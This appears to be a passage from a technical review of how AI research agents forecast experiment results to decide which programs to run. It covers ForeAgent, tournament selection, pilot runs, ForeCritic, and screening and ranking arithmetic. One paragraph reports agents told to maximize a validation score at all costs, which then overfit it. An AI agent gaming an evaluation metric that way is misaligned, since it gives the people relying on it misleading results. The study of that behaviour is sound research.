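| AIDE without predictions | 45.4 | – | 9.9 | – |
| Compare programs in pairs | 47.1 | 48.3 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Combine the four into a new program | 47.5 | 52.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
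| Take the best predicted score | 50.2 | 52.9 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| Revise one program repeatedly | 51.3 | 55.4 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Best predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty | 52.1 | 51.1 | 8.9 | 6.2 |

All five rules did better than AIDE alone, but most of the differences are within the margin of error. Without the gate, only the last rule's gain of 6.7 points (standard error 2.5) is clearly larger than chance, though it is the largest of five gains. The saving in time is more certain. The gate reduced running time by 30% to 40%, with no clear loss of quality. In a separate test, a gate that skipped runs at random reached about the same percentile as the confidence gate but needed 5.5 hours of real runs instead of 4.5.

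Most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding broken programs. Ko and colleagues took 153 points from earlier searches, had the agent write four programs at each, and ran them all. A program picked at random produced a valid submission 26% of the time. Picking at random among those that MLE-World predicted would work raised this to 42% and the average percentile from 10.9 to 16.4. Picking the one with the best predicted score instead added only another 0.7 percentile points, with a standard error of 0.8.

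The agent in these tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that wrote a lot of faulty code. In the eight-hour searches without predictions, 84% of its runs crashed. A stronger model would make fewer coding mistakes, so it would probably gain less from a predictor that is mainly good at spotting them.

### Why failed runs matter

Some experiments crash, and others finish but don't improve the score. Papers rarely report either kind of failure, so predictors trained on published ideas have few failures to learn from. *Reproducibility* (2025) says negative results go unreported because journals often reject them, writing them up takes time from other work, they attract few citations, and funders prefer successes. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which about two-thirds of the null results were never written up.

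Ko and colleagues kept failed runs because, they write, a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where the agent most needs it. They give no figures for such a model. Wang and colleagues also recommend keeping experiments that brought no improvement, but they didn't test leaving them out.

More direct evidence comes from other fields. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites work by Toniato and colleagues, in which adding failed chemical reactions to a language model's training data made its predictions more accurate. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, Hanchun Wang (2026) had one agent turn each failed attempt into a short record. A second agent had to accept or reject each record before proposing its next experiment. The second agent solved mathematical physics problems that agents without the records could not,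 and the records also helped on a different set of equations.

If a good idea fails because of a bug and the record contains only the poor score, a predictor trained on that record may learn to reject the idea. Records therefore need the code and the error as well as the result. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes public databases of null results in a standard format, with the hypothesis, the procedure and the size of the effect. Zhao and colleagues recommend that groups also log scores often during training and note which earlier run, if any, each run started from. Every forecasting method they tested lost most of its skill on public runs with sparse logs.

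Some kinds of failure may be hard to predict even with good records. MLE-World does well on crashes because their causes are often visible in the code. Zhao and colleagues tried to detect later failures in training runs that had started normally, using the training curves and the descriptions. The best general method caught only 41% of these failures when it raised a false alarm on one in five healthy runs.

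### Small models and expensive records

The largest language model that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch had about 190 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. Records would be most useful if experiments on small models helped predict experiments on large ones, which take more compute, but they barely tested this. The closest case is OLMo3-190M, where the records included experiments on the 100-million-parameter version. The correlation rose by only 0.06, which could be chance. Wang and colleagues also included experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, but they tested records from other environments only on the small models.

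The comparisons also leave out the cost of producing the records. At $3 per H100 hour, the full collection cost about $516,000. If each of the other four environments supplied an equal share of the 244 records for Qwen3, those records took about 10,500 H100 hours, as much compute as 89 experiments on Qwen3 itself. In the simulated search, the predictor started with 244 records and then chose 24 experiments, so producing the records took about ten times as many experiments as the search. Running that many experiments just to improve one search would not be worthwhile. The records are worthwhile if a group already has them or can reuse them many times, which favours organizations with large archives.

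MLE-World had an even larger advantage, with nearly half a million earlier runs on the same 17 contests. AIDE had no access to these runs when it worked alone. Ko and colleagues didn't test a version of AIDE that could look them up directly, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a trained predictor.

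## How prediction accuracy translates into fewer experiments

A predictor can save many experiments without being very accurate. If forecasts and results are normally distributed, running only the candidate that Claude Opus 5.5 ranks highest out of sixteen gains about as much, on average, as running six at random and keeping the best. The saving depends on how often ideas work, how many candidates there are, and how noisy the runs are. The candidate with the highest forecast is not always the best one to run, because some experiments are worth more for what researchers learn from them.

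### Screening out likely failures

Suppose a research agent has 100 ideas, of which 10 would work. Running them all takes 10 runs per success. Suppose the agent instead runs only the ideas that a predictor passes, and the predictor passes 80% of the ideas that would work and 30% of those that wouldn't. The agent then runs 8 good ideas and 27 bad ones, for a total of 35 runs, or about 4.4 per success. It also misses two ideas that would have worked.

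In general,

runs per success = 1 + (bad ideas per good idea) × (share of bad ideas passed ÷ share of good ideas passed)

Here, that is 1 + 9 × 0.3 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 4.4. The same predictor saves very different amounts depending on how often ideas work:

| Ideas that work | Runs per success, no predictor | Runs per success, with predictor | Runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 38 | 62% |
| 10% | 10 | 4.4 | 56% |
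| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 31% |
| 88% | 1.14 | 1.05 | 8% |

The last row uses the success rate of Claude Fable 5.1's attempted improvements in the Kaggle test. Of every 100 ideas at that rate, the predictor would reject about 18 good ones and save about 8 bad runs. Screening is therefore most useful when most of an agent's ideas fail.

Losing good ideas matters less if new ones are easy to generate. To get 8 successes, an agent needs 100 ideas with the predictor instead of 80, but it runs only 35 experiments instead of 80. The predictor is worth using unless the ideas it rejects include the best ones.

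With these pass rates, one predictor can't reduce the runs per success by more than 62.5%, however rare good ideas are, but adding a second could reduce them further. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models drug development as a series of such screens. Each screen multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by the pass rate for good candidates divided by the pass rate for bad ones. A second predictor as good as the first would leave 6.4 good ideas and 8.1 bad ones, or about 2.3 runs per success, though the two predictors together would reject 3.6 of the 10 good ideas.

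That calculation holds only if the two predictors make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely for language models trained on much the same text. Averaging many models' forecasts has the same weakness. Arbuzov (2026) calculates in *Decision System Engineering* that twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges.

### Running the highest-ranked candidate

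Screening counts all successes equally, regardless of size. When an agent can run only one experiment, the goal is to pick the candidate with the largest gain, so the useful measure is the average gain of the top-ranked candidate.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the candidates' gains, and r the correlation between forecasts and gains. If the two are jointly normal, a candidate whose forecast is z standard deviations above the average forecast has an expected gain of r × z × σ above the average candidate. The highest of N forecasts is on average m standard deviations above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. So the top-ranked candidate's expected gain is

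r × m × σ

above the average candidate. Plant breeders use a similar product, which *A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and Procedures in Plant Breeding* calls the breeder's equation, to calculate how much a crop improves when they select the best plants.

A perfect predictor would gain m × σ, so r is the fraction of the best candidate's advantage that an imperfect predictor captures. Bansal and colleagues give this fraction as the square root of R². With 16 candidates, m is about 1.77. In their test, Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.49, so r = 0.70 and its top-ranked candidate would gain about 1.24σ.

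The best of k random runs gains, on average, the expected maximum of k draws. A table from the University of Washington lists this maximum as 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.27 for six, so matching 1.24σ takes about six random runs.

| Predictor | R² | r | Gain of top-ranked of 16 | Random runs to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 1.24σ | about 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 1.13σ | about 5 |
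| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.09σ | 4 to 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.75σ | 2 to 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.64σ | 2 to 3 |

These gains are relative to the average idea, which may make the score worse. If the average idea worsens the score by 1σ, Opus 5.5's top choice would improve it by only 0.24σ. The R² values also come from a set in which half of the ideas were meant to worsen the score, so they are probably higher than they would be if every idea were meant to improve it.

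An agent that can do three runs would gain more. The best of Opus 5.5's top three would gain about 1.6σ, as much as the best of eleven or twelve random runs and close to the 1.77σ from running all sixteen. The best of Kimi K3's top three would gain about 1.3σ, as much as the best of about six random runs, so even a weak predictor could halve the number of runs.

More candidates are a poor substitute for accuracy because the expected maximum grows slowly. Kimi K3 would have to choose from about 2,000 candidates instead of 16 for its top-ranked candidate to gain 1.24σ. Scannell and Bosley similarly found that when good drug candidates are rare, raising a screen's correlation with clinical results by 0.1 often helps more than screening ten times as many candidates.

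With a reasonably accurate predictor, considering more candidates can greatly increase a project's chance of success. *DrugGym*, a simulation of drug discovery, allowed each project to make up to 200 molecules. The success rate was 7% with no scoring model and 73% when a model scored 20 molecules for every one tested.

### Converting pairwise accuracy

Many studies report only pairwise accuracy, which converts to a correlation under the same normal assumption. Take two random candidates. The difference between their forecasts and the difference between their gains also have correlation r, and the predictor is right when the two differences have the same sign. Two normal variables with correlation r behave like measurements of one random point along two directions that are an angle θ apart, with cos θ = r. The signs differ with probability θ/π, so

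accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

and r = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)). An accuracy of 61.5% corresponds to r of about 0.35, and 77% to about 0.75. With 16 candidates, the first predictor's top choice would gain about 0.62σ, worth two to three random runs, and the second's about 1.32σ, worth between six and seven.

The conversion from accuracy to r works only if the test pairs are a random sample of the choices an agent would face. Test sets often break this condition by leaving out close pairs. A predictor with r = 0.35 is right on 60% of pairs whose gains differ by 1σ and 79% of pairs whose gains differ by 3σ. If it were tested only on the 3σ pairs, the formula would give r = 0.78.

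Wen and colleagues' 77% accuracy on published ideas is also hard to convert into a correlation, because the two-order scoring is stricter and the pairs came from many different papers. The correlation of 0.75 therefore doesn't show how well the model would rank sixteen new ideas for one project.

Pairwise accuracy can also be misleading when only a few candidates matter. For example, 5 of 100 candidates might bring large gains while the other 95 differ only slightly. A predictor that always ranks the five above the rest but otherwise guesses gets only 55% of pairs right, because 90% of the pairs contain two unimportant candidates. The formula gives it a correlation of 0.15, yet it is nearly ideal for choosing experiments. A predictor that orders the 95 perfectly but places the five at random gets 95% of pairs right, even though it is no better than chance at finding the large gains.

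### How well the normal model fits

Wang and colleagues' tests on five small language models allow a rough check of the ranking arithmetic for choosing three candidates from sixteen. Without records of earlier experiments, the average rank correlation was 0.63. At that correlation, the predictor should eliminate about 79% of the regret of choosing at random, and it eliminated 77%. With records from other environments, the correlation was 0.73, for which the expected reduction is about 87%, and the actual reduction was 89%.

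The individual language models fit the formula much less well. Without records, the predictor had a correlation of 0.42 on Marin. The formula implies that this would eliminate 57% of the regret, but the predictor eliminated 93%. On Nanochat, a correlation of 0.57 implies 73%, but the actual figure was 40%. Each test had only 71 interventions, so a few of the best ones had a large effect on regret. The formula may be reasonably accurate on average over many projects but far off for any one of them.

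Rare large successes make this worse. If most of the possible gain comes from one idea in a hundred, the predictor needs to identify that idea, and its correlation over ordinary ideas is little evidence that it can. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with non-normal distributions and often, but not always, got similar results.

The arithmetic also depends on candidates being independent, but an agent often proposes variations on one idea. These tend to succeed or fail together, so there is less to gain by choosing among them. If σ is the uncertainty in each candidate's gain and any two gains have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 16 is on average 1.25σ above the pool's average, compared with 1.77σ for independent candidates. A predictor that overrates one variation will probably overrate the others too, so if an agent runs the top three, all three may be overrated for the same reason.

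### Noise, cost and disappointment

Noise in the runs lowers a predictor's measured accuracy, but it can make choosing by forecast more useful compared with running random candidates and keeping the best. The best measured score among six random candidates is partly luck. If noise makes up a fifth of the variance in measured gains, that candidate's gain would shrink from 1.27σ to about 1.01σ on average in a repeat run. The 1.24σ gain for Opus 5.5's top choice wouldn't shrink, because the model chose it before seeing any noisy result. Matching that gain would take about ten random runs instead of six.

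Forecasting costs little compared with running an expensive experiment. Wang and colleagues spent about $6.30 on sixteen forecasts and about $127 on a typical run, so forecasting and then running one candidate costs $133, compared with about $760 for six random runs. Forecasting may not save money when experiments are cheap. The Kaggle programs could run for at most 15 minutes, which would cost $0.75 at the same hourly rate. For the price of sixteen forecasts and one such run, a researcher could run nine random candidates, the best of which would gain about 1.49σ. Shorter prompts would make the forecasts cheaper, but a predictor still has to cost much less than the experiments it replaces.

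The candidate with the highest predicted result tends to do worse than predicted, even if the predictions are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this for estimates in general in *The optimizer's curse*. In their example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest estimate averages 0.85.

For Opus 5.5, the highest of 16 forecasts would average about 1.54σ, compared with an actual gain of 1.24σ. The calculation of runs saved uses the actual gain, so it already allows for this. Multiplying the forecasts by 0.8, as before, would remove the overestimate under the normal model, but in practice it may not correct the top-ranked ideas enough. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that choosing by a model's estimates can produce large false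 benefits even when the model is accurate and well calibrated. Of the 55 *Management Science* papers they checked, 53 estimated benefits in this flawed way.

### What a run can teach

A candidate with a lower forecast and a wide range of possible results may be a better experiment than the one with the highest expected gain, because the researcher can keep the change if it works and drop it if it doesn't. If the result of the candidate with the highest expected gain is certain, the researcher learns nothing by running it and could adopt the change without a test.

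Bayesian optimization is the standard method for making this trade-off. In the version *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes, the researcher fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far and uses it to predict the outcome of every untested candidate, with an uncertainty for each prediction. An acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a value for running that candidate. The researcher runs the candidate with the highest value, adds the result to the data and repeats.

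The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. If the best tested gain is B and the new candidate's gain is g, the improvement is g − B when g is larger and zero otherwise. Expected improvement is the average of this improvement over the possible values of g. It rises with both the forecast and the forecast's uncertainty.

Expected improvement assumes that the researcher will only adopt a candidate that has been run. An alternative, the knowledge gradient, drops this assumption and measures how much a run is expected to raise the forecast gain of the candidate the researcher would then adopt, whether or not that candidate has been run. A run whose result is certain in advance therefore has a value of zero.

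Suppose the best tested change has gained 1.0σ and there are two new candidates, whose gains are independent and normally distributed:

| Candidate | Forecast | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Expected improvement | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small adjustment | 1.1σ | 0.1σ | 0.11σ | 0.01σ |
| Unusual idea | 0.8σ | 0.8σ | 0.23σ | 0.19σ |

The unusual idea is the better experiment by both measures, even though it has a lower forecast than the small adjustment and will probably turn out worse than the change already tested. Running the small adjustment has almost no value under the knowledge gradient, because the researcher would adopt it without testing it and the result is unlikely to change that decision.

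The knowledge gradient can also include the value of what a run reveals about other candidates. For example, a run with a higher learning rate might score badly but show that lower rates are worth trying. Frazier notes that this information can make the run valuable even if its result is worse than the best so far. Both measures account for only the next run, however, and planning a whole series of experiments this way usually takes too much computation.

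The predictors from Bansal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues return a single number, so they give no uncertainty estimate to use in these calculations. Wang and colleagues ask for the median gain, which can undervalue ideas with a low chance of a large gain. An idea with a 30% chance of gaining 3σ and a 70% chance of gaining nothing has a median gain of zero but an average gain of 0.9σ. Wang and colleagues also leave open how an agent should balance immediate gains against knowledge for later decisions.

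Bayesian optimization can't simply replace language models here. It works best with fewer than about 20 numerical settings, according to Frazier, and most research ideas don't fit that form. An idea described in words may also leave choices to whoever carries it out, and *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) notes that the resulting experiments can differ in how much they reveal.

In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches. They observe that open-ended research agents usually work without explicit estimates of uncertainty, and that language models' own estimates can be poorly calibrated. Their agent, Sara, reads instructions and past results, and gets forecasts, uncertainties and suggestions from a Bayesian optimization program. It can then follow a suggestion, change it or redefine the search.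 Sara performed as well as leading Bayesian methods when it had no prior knowledge of the problem, and outperformed standard Bayesian optimization when given such knowledge in words.

### Good ideas that nobody runs

An agent that never runs low-rated ideas will miss some good ones and won't find out. Opus 5.5 wrongly predicted that a stronger penalty on large weights would hurt the dog breed classifier. Bansal and colleagues discovered the mistake only because they ran every idea. An agent that followed the prediction would have rejected the change without testing it.

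If a predictor wrongly predicts that strong penalties always hurt, the agent never tests them, and its records contain no example of one that helped. Updating the predictor on those records won't correct the error, and its accuracy on the ideas that did run may still look excellent.

In the screening example, after 35 runs, such an agent has found 8 good ideas among those that passed. It has no results for the 65 rejected ideas, so its results don't show whether those include 2 good ideas or 20.

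Running a few rejected ideas at random would give an unbiased check, but it is slow when good ideas are rare. If 2 of the 65 rejected ideas are good, running 5 of them has only about a 15% chance of finding one. Numerical forecasts make the check more informative because every run shows how large the error was, even when the idea fails. Small pilot runs are another option, available to an agent's predictor in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026). They can reveal some mistakes with less compute than a full run, if the small run resembles the full one.

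## Research agents that choose which candidates to run

In 2026, three research groups built predictors into working research agents and measured how much time the predictors saved. The reported speed-ups range from 1.55 to 7.5 times, but the groups measured different things. The largest test found the smallest speed-ups, and it also found that an agent's final score would rise only modestly even if the agent could run every candidate at each step without using extra time and keep the best.

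### Where a predictor enters the search

Most agents that work on machine learning problems write a program, run it, read the output and revise it, as AIDE did in the tests of MLE-World. AIDE stores its programs in a tree, with each revision branching off from the program it revises. At each step, it drafts a program from scratch, repairs a broken one or improves the best one so far. At the end, it submits the program with the highest score.

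The agent measures these scores on validation data, which it holds back from training. The final score comes from test data that the agent never sees. *MARS* (2026) formally defines the task as finding the program with the highest test score within a time limit, using only validation scores to guide the search.

Research agents spend most of their time running the programs they write. A single run on MLE-bench can last up to nine hours, according to *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) notes that on tasks that need a lot of computing, an agent that runs one program at a time can test only about 1 to 20 a day. Because writing a program is much quicker than running it, the agent can write several revisions, have a predictor compare them, and run only the most promising one.

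### Judging programs by their code

Zheng and colleagues first tested how well language models make this comparison. They collected programs that AIDE and a related agent, AutoMind, had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks. They kept 895 varied programs that had run without crashing, paired programs for the same task, and dropped pairs with no clear winner, which left 18,438 pairs. For each pair, a language model read the task description, a report on the data and both programs, then predicted which program had the better test score and stated its confidence.

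DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, was right on 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 on 58.8%. Always choosing the program that another language model rated as more complex was right on 50.8%. These figures are less certain than the number of pairs suggests, because each program appears in about 41 pairs. DeepSeek's accuracy depended heavily on the task. It was 76% for matching patent phrases but 39% for predicting forest cover from map data, which is worse than guessing.

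The data report raised DeepSeek's score. To produce it, GPT-5.1 wrote a script that calculated statistics on the data, and a person checked that the script ran without errors. GPT-5.1 then described the results in words and explained what they implied for the choice of model. On a subset of 2,292 pairs, DeepSeek scored 56.7% with only the task description and code, 59.0% with the raw statistics added, and 61.3% with the written report. Adding irrelevant context instead gave 56.8%, so the gain came from the report's content and not from a longer prompt.

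In one example, the report showed that a task had only about 5,500 training examples. The model correctly chose a set of decision trees over a large neural network, reasoning that the network would overfit by learning quirks of the training examples that don't hold for new ones. People who judged the same pair chose the network.

DeepSeek also had to pick the best program from longer lists. Its accuracy fell from 61.3% with two programs to 43.4% with three, 35.0% with four and 31.1% with five. Random guessing also becomes less accurate, falling from 50% with two programs to 20% with five. The rank correlation stayed between 0.22 and 0.25 at every length, so the model's judgement was about equally weak throughout. Zheng and colleagues conclude instead that the model can't compare programs consistently beyond pairs.

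### When the validation score picks the wrong program

Running both programs doesn't always identify the better one either. In the same collection, the program with the better validation score had the better test score in only 72.2% of pairs. That is 22 points better than guessing, and DeepSeek beat guessing by about half that margin without running either program.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting and to differences between the validation and test data. An agent that tries hundreds of programs and keeps the one with the best validation score may pick one that happens to suit the validation examples. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing the final program by test score instead of validation score raised the share of runs that earned a Kaggle medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

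Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that most of the problem is noise. Agents like AIDE usually divide the data themselves and report their own scores. An agent can then build on the wrong program because that program got an easy set of validation examples, or because a bug gave a useless program a perfect score.

To test this, they used the same data split for every program, hid the validation labels from the agent, and calculated scores outside the agent. They used one hidden part of the data to guide the search and another to choose which program to submit. Between 24 and 72 hours, the agent's average percentile on Kaggle leaderboards rose from 71.8 to 76.0 with these measures, but stayed at about 57 without them. Choosing the final program by its test score would have added only about 4 points.

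The scores that guided the agent's search worked almost as well for choosing the final program as scores on data it had never used, which suggests little overfitting. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, also found little overfitting in ordinary use, but they could provoke it by giving agents direct access to the validation data and telling them to maximize the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on fresh data.

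A noisy validation score makes predictors look better by comparison, because choosing candidates by that score is less reliable than it seems. It also limits how much predictors can help, because an agent that picks a good candidate may still discard it after an unlucky run.

### Writing ten programs and running one

Zheng and colleagues' agent, ForeAgent, changes AIDE's improvement step. It writes ten revisions, has DeepSeek-V3.2 compare them in pairs, and runs only the winner. To limit mistakes, it relies on a comparison only when the model's stated confidence is at least 0.7. On the collected pairs, the model was right more often when it was more confident.

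Zheng and colleagues compared ForeAgent with AIDE on five scientific tasks, two of which were not among the original 26. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with a limit of 12 hours. The table shows the average share of human contestants that each agent beat.

| Task | AIDE | ForeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how fast vaccine RNA degrades | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Tell icebergs from ships | 47.5% | 53.1% |
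| Predict pressure in a ventilator | 30.8% | 29.5% |
| Find cacti in aerial photographs | 69.8% | 87.7% |
| Find cancer in tissue images | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Average | 69.5% | 73.9% |

The reported 6% gain is relative, and the absolute gain is 4.4 percentage points. About four-fifths of it came from the cactus task, where AIDE's results had a standard deviation of 15.7 points over three attempts, so the gain could easily be luck. On two other tasks, AIDE already beat nearly everyone and had no room to improve.

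A variant that ran the top two revisions instead of one averaged 64.2%, worse than AIDE without any predictor. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to misleading validation scores, since running more programs gives the agent more chances to choose one with a misleading score. That may be part of the reason, but such a large drop from a small change also suggests that averages over 15 attempts are too noisy to measure a gain of 4.4 points.

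The evidence that ForeAgent ran better candidates is stronger. When the agents revised a program to improve it, the test score rose 53% of the time for ForeAgent and 30% for AIDE, a difference much larger than the variation between attempts would explain. ForeAgent therefore needed about 1.9 runs for each improvement in test score, compared with 3.3 for AIDE.

Zheng and colleagues also report that ForeAgent reached its peak performance in a sixth of the time and explored 3.2 times as many programs as AIDE. However, ForeAgent averaged 99.6 programs per attempt and AIDE averaged 44.0, a ratio of only 2.3. The 3.2 figure may be an average of the ratios on each task.

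### A knockout among fifteen candidates

*AI Research Preference Models*, by Foster, Al Omari and colleagues at Meta, describes a much larger test. It used AIRA-dojo, an agent that searches a tree of programs as AIDE does and always revises the one with the best validation score. At each step, the modified agent writes 15 candidates. A language model compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the overall winner.

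For each comparison, the prompt also includes earlier programs from the same search with their scores. The model is instructed to choose the candidate more likely to lead to a good result after several more revisions, and not to penalize bugs that are easy to fix. The same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, writes and judges the candidates, so any improvement comes from the tournament rather than from a stronger judge.

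The agent worked on 20 tasks from AIRS-Bench, a benchmark that takes its problems from published papers. It had 24 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip for each task and made ten attempts. A score of 0 matches the worst agent on record and 1 matches the best published result. The scale is logarithmic, so halving the remaining error always adds the same amount to the score. For example, if the worst agent got 60% accuracy on a task and the best published result is 95%, the error falls from 40% to 5% as the score rises from 0 to 1. That is three halvings, so 80% accuracy scores 0.33 and 90% scores 0.67.

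| How the agent chose among 15 candidates | Final score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random (equivalent to the ordinary agent) | 0.684 | 24.0 |
| By reasoning | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| By reasoning after short pilot runs | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| By validation score, with the extra runs free | 0.748 | – |
| By test score, with the extra runs free | 0.759 | – |

The improvements are small but probably real. On a randomly chosen task, an attempt with either kind of tournament had about a 59% chance of beating an ordinary attempt. The lower ends of the 95% intervals were 50.7% for tournaments using reasoning alone and 50.2% for those with pilot runs, just above the 50% that would mean no difference.

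In the fourth row, the agent ran all 15 candidates at every step and kept the one with the best validation score, but only the chosen candidate's run time counted towards the 24-hour limit. This raised the final score by just 0.064, from 0.684 to 0.748, which in the example above would correspond to an increase in accuracy from about 90.4% to 91.6%. Reasoning alone achieved 42% of that gain, and reasoning after pilot runs achieved 70%.

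Choosing better among the 15 candidates adds so little partly because they all come from the same model and usually revise the same program, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave an agent eight chips but had it write every program from scratch. After 72 hours, it performed about as well as a one-chip agent that built on its earlier programs.

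The 0.748 isn't a strict upper limit, however, because the agent always kept the candidate with the best immediate score. A candidate that scores worse at first might lead to better programs later, so a predictor that could recognize such candidates might do better than running them all. Foster and colleagues asked their model to look for long-term promise, but the results don't show whether it could recognize it.

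The two free-run scores are close together because Foster and colleagues used the fixed, hidden validation data that Hambardzumyan and colleagues had introduced. Because the validation scores were reliable, a predictor also added nothing once programs had run. When Foster and colleagues had language models choose which finished program to submit, the models did no better than picking the program with the highest validation score, and they did worse as the list of programs grew.

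### What five minutes of running adds

In the version of the agent that uses pilot runs, a language model has a few minutes on a chip to write and run small experiments on the candidates. It might train each one for fewer passes over the data or on only part of it, or skip a step that averages several models. It then summarizes the findings, and a language model chooses the winner.

Foster and colleagues measured the accuracy of both methods on 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier searches on 40 other tasks, which involved images, video and audio. The correct answer in each pair was the candidate that had led to the best test score, either directly or through later revisions.

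| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning only | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning only | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning only | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 after reading all three models' reasoning | 69.4% |
| GPT-5 with 5 minutes of pilot runs | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 with 30 minutes of pilot runs | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 with 4 hours of pilot runs | 84.0% |

Five minutes of pilot runs raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points, far more than combining three leading models did. Extending the pilots from 30 minutes to four hours added only about one point. The test may favour pilots because they measure early performance, and the original agent spent more time revising candidates that scored well early on. Those candidates therefore had more chances to lead to a high score.

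Evidence from earlier runs also seems to help when the model only reasons. Its choices were right 65.1% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no earlier scores and 81.2% when it mentioned five or more. Some of this difference may arise because pairs with more relevant history are easier to judge.

Pilots run on the full data were more reliable than those run on a sample. Accuracy fell when a pilot left out the learning rate schedule or simplified the methods that create extra training examples, because many candidates depended on these features. The model also tended to stop well before its time ran out. Foster and colleagues got more useful pilots by telling it that it had 45 minutes when it had five.

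Pilots improved the final score by less than one might expect from their accuracy, partly because their running time counted towards the 24 hours. The agent with pilots fell behind early in the search and overtook the others later. The time spent on a five-minute pilot would matter much less if each full experiment took days, but the pilot would then cover a smaller part of the experiment and might predict the result less accurately.

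### Predicting the choice instead of the run

A predictor can work out how each program would run and compare the predicted results, or it can judge directly which program will perform best. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue for judging directly and call a predictor that does this a world reward model.

Their main proof is short. Let X stand for everything the predictor reads, and let η_k be the probability, given X, that program k would win if all the programs ran. Suppose the predictor chooses program k with probability π_k. An imagined run is built from X and perhaps some random numbers, so it contains no information about the real run beyond what is already in X. The predictor's chance of being right is therefore

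Σ π_k η_k ≤ max η_k

because an average can't be larger than its largest term. A predictor that always chooses the program with the highest η_k reaches this limit without imagining any run.

Suppose the code and task description together give program A a 70% chance of beating program B. A predictor that always chooses A is right 70% of the time. If imagined runs lead it to choose B in one case out of five, it is right only 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). Pilot runs can raise its accuracy above 70% because they are real and produce new information.

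Lee and colleagues argue that imagining the run could do harm, partly because mistakes can accumulate. If a run has H stages and the predictor's error at each stage is at most ε, the error in the predicted score can grow to Hε, plus any error in judging the final result.

Second, most of a program's output has little to do with its score, so a model trained to reproduce the output may learn the wrong thing. In the paper's artificial example, each program produces one bit that shows success and ten irrelevant bits. The success bit is 1 with probability 0.8 for program A and 0.3 for program B, while each irrelevant bit is 1 with probability 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. A model that must use a single probability for all of a program's bits learns their average, about 0.16 for A and 0.85 for B, and so always chooses B, the worse program. Real language models don't have that restriction, so the example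 shows that the problem is possible but not that it is common.

The proof limits what any predictor can achieve with given information, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning can still bring a real model closer to that limit. DeepSeek's accuracy on the program pairs was 55.9% when it answered immediately and 61.3% when it reasoned first.

Separate evidence suggests that an agent can manage with comparisons alone. Bertran and colleagues told an agent only whether each new program beat its best so far. Across eight datasets, the agent did about as well as it did with full scores. Foster and colleagues also chose comparisons over score forecasts, because language models' forecasts had been unreliable in their early experiments.

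### ForeCritic's accuracy

Lee and colleagues trained a world reward model called ForeCritic on 5,000 of the program pairs that Zheng and colleagues had collected. The 9-billion-parameter model takes the task, the data report and both programs as input, and outputs each program's probability of winning without generating any text. It was 79.4% accurate on 12,438 other pairs from the collection, up from 54.5% before this training.

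That is higher than the 72.2% from comparing validation scores, which Zheng and colleagues had suggested as a practical ceiling for prediction. But ForeCritic had an advantage because it was trained on test results from the same 26 tasks, often for the same programs. In about half of the test pairs, both programs had appeared in its training data, but in different pairs. If it learned that A beat B and B beat C, it could predict that A would beat C without analyzing the programs.

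On the 501 pairs in which both programs were new to it, ForeCritic was 71.5% accurate, about the same as comparing validation scores. Lee and colleagues also tested it on 91 pairs of new programs from another collection, MLE-Dojo. These pairs covered ten tasks, only one of which was in the training data. ForeCritic was right on 70.3% of them, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, answering without reasoning, was right on 63.7%. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance.

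These results show that training on real outcomes helps, but they don't test whether predicting which candidate to choose works better than predicting what each run will produce. ForeCritic differs from the reasoning models in both its training and its form of answer. A fair test would be to train a second model of the same size on the same runs to predict their output or scores, and compare the two. Lee and colleagues say they would have liked to make such a comparison.

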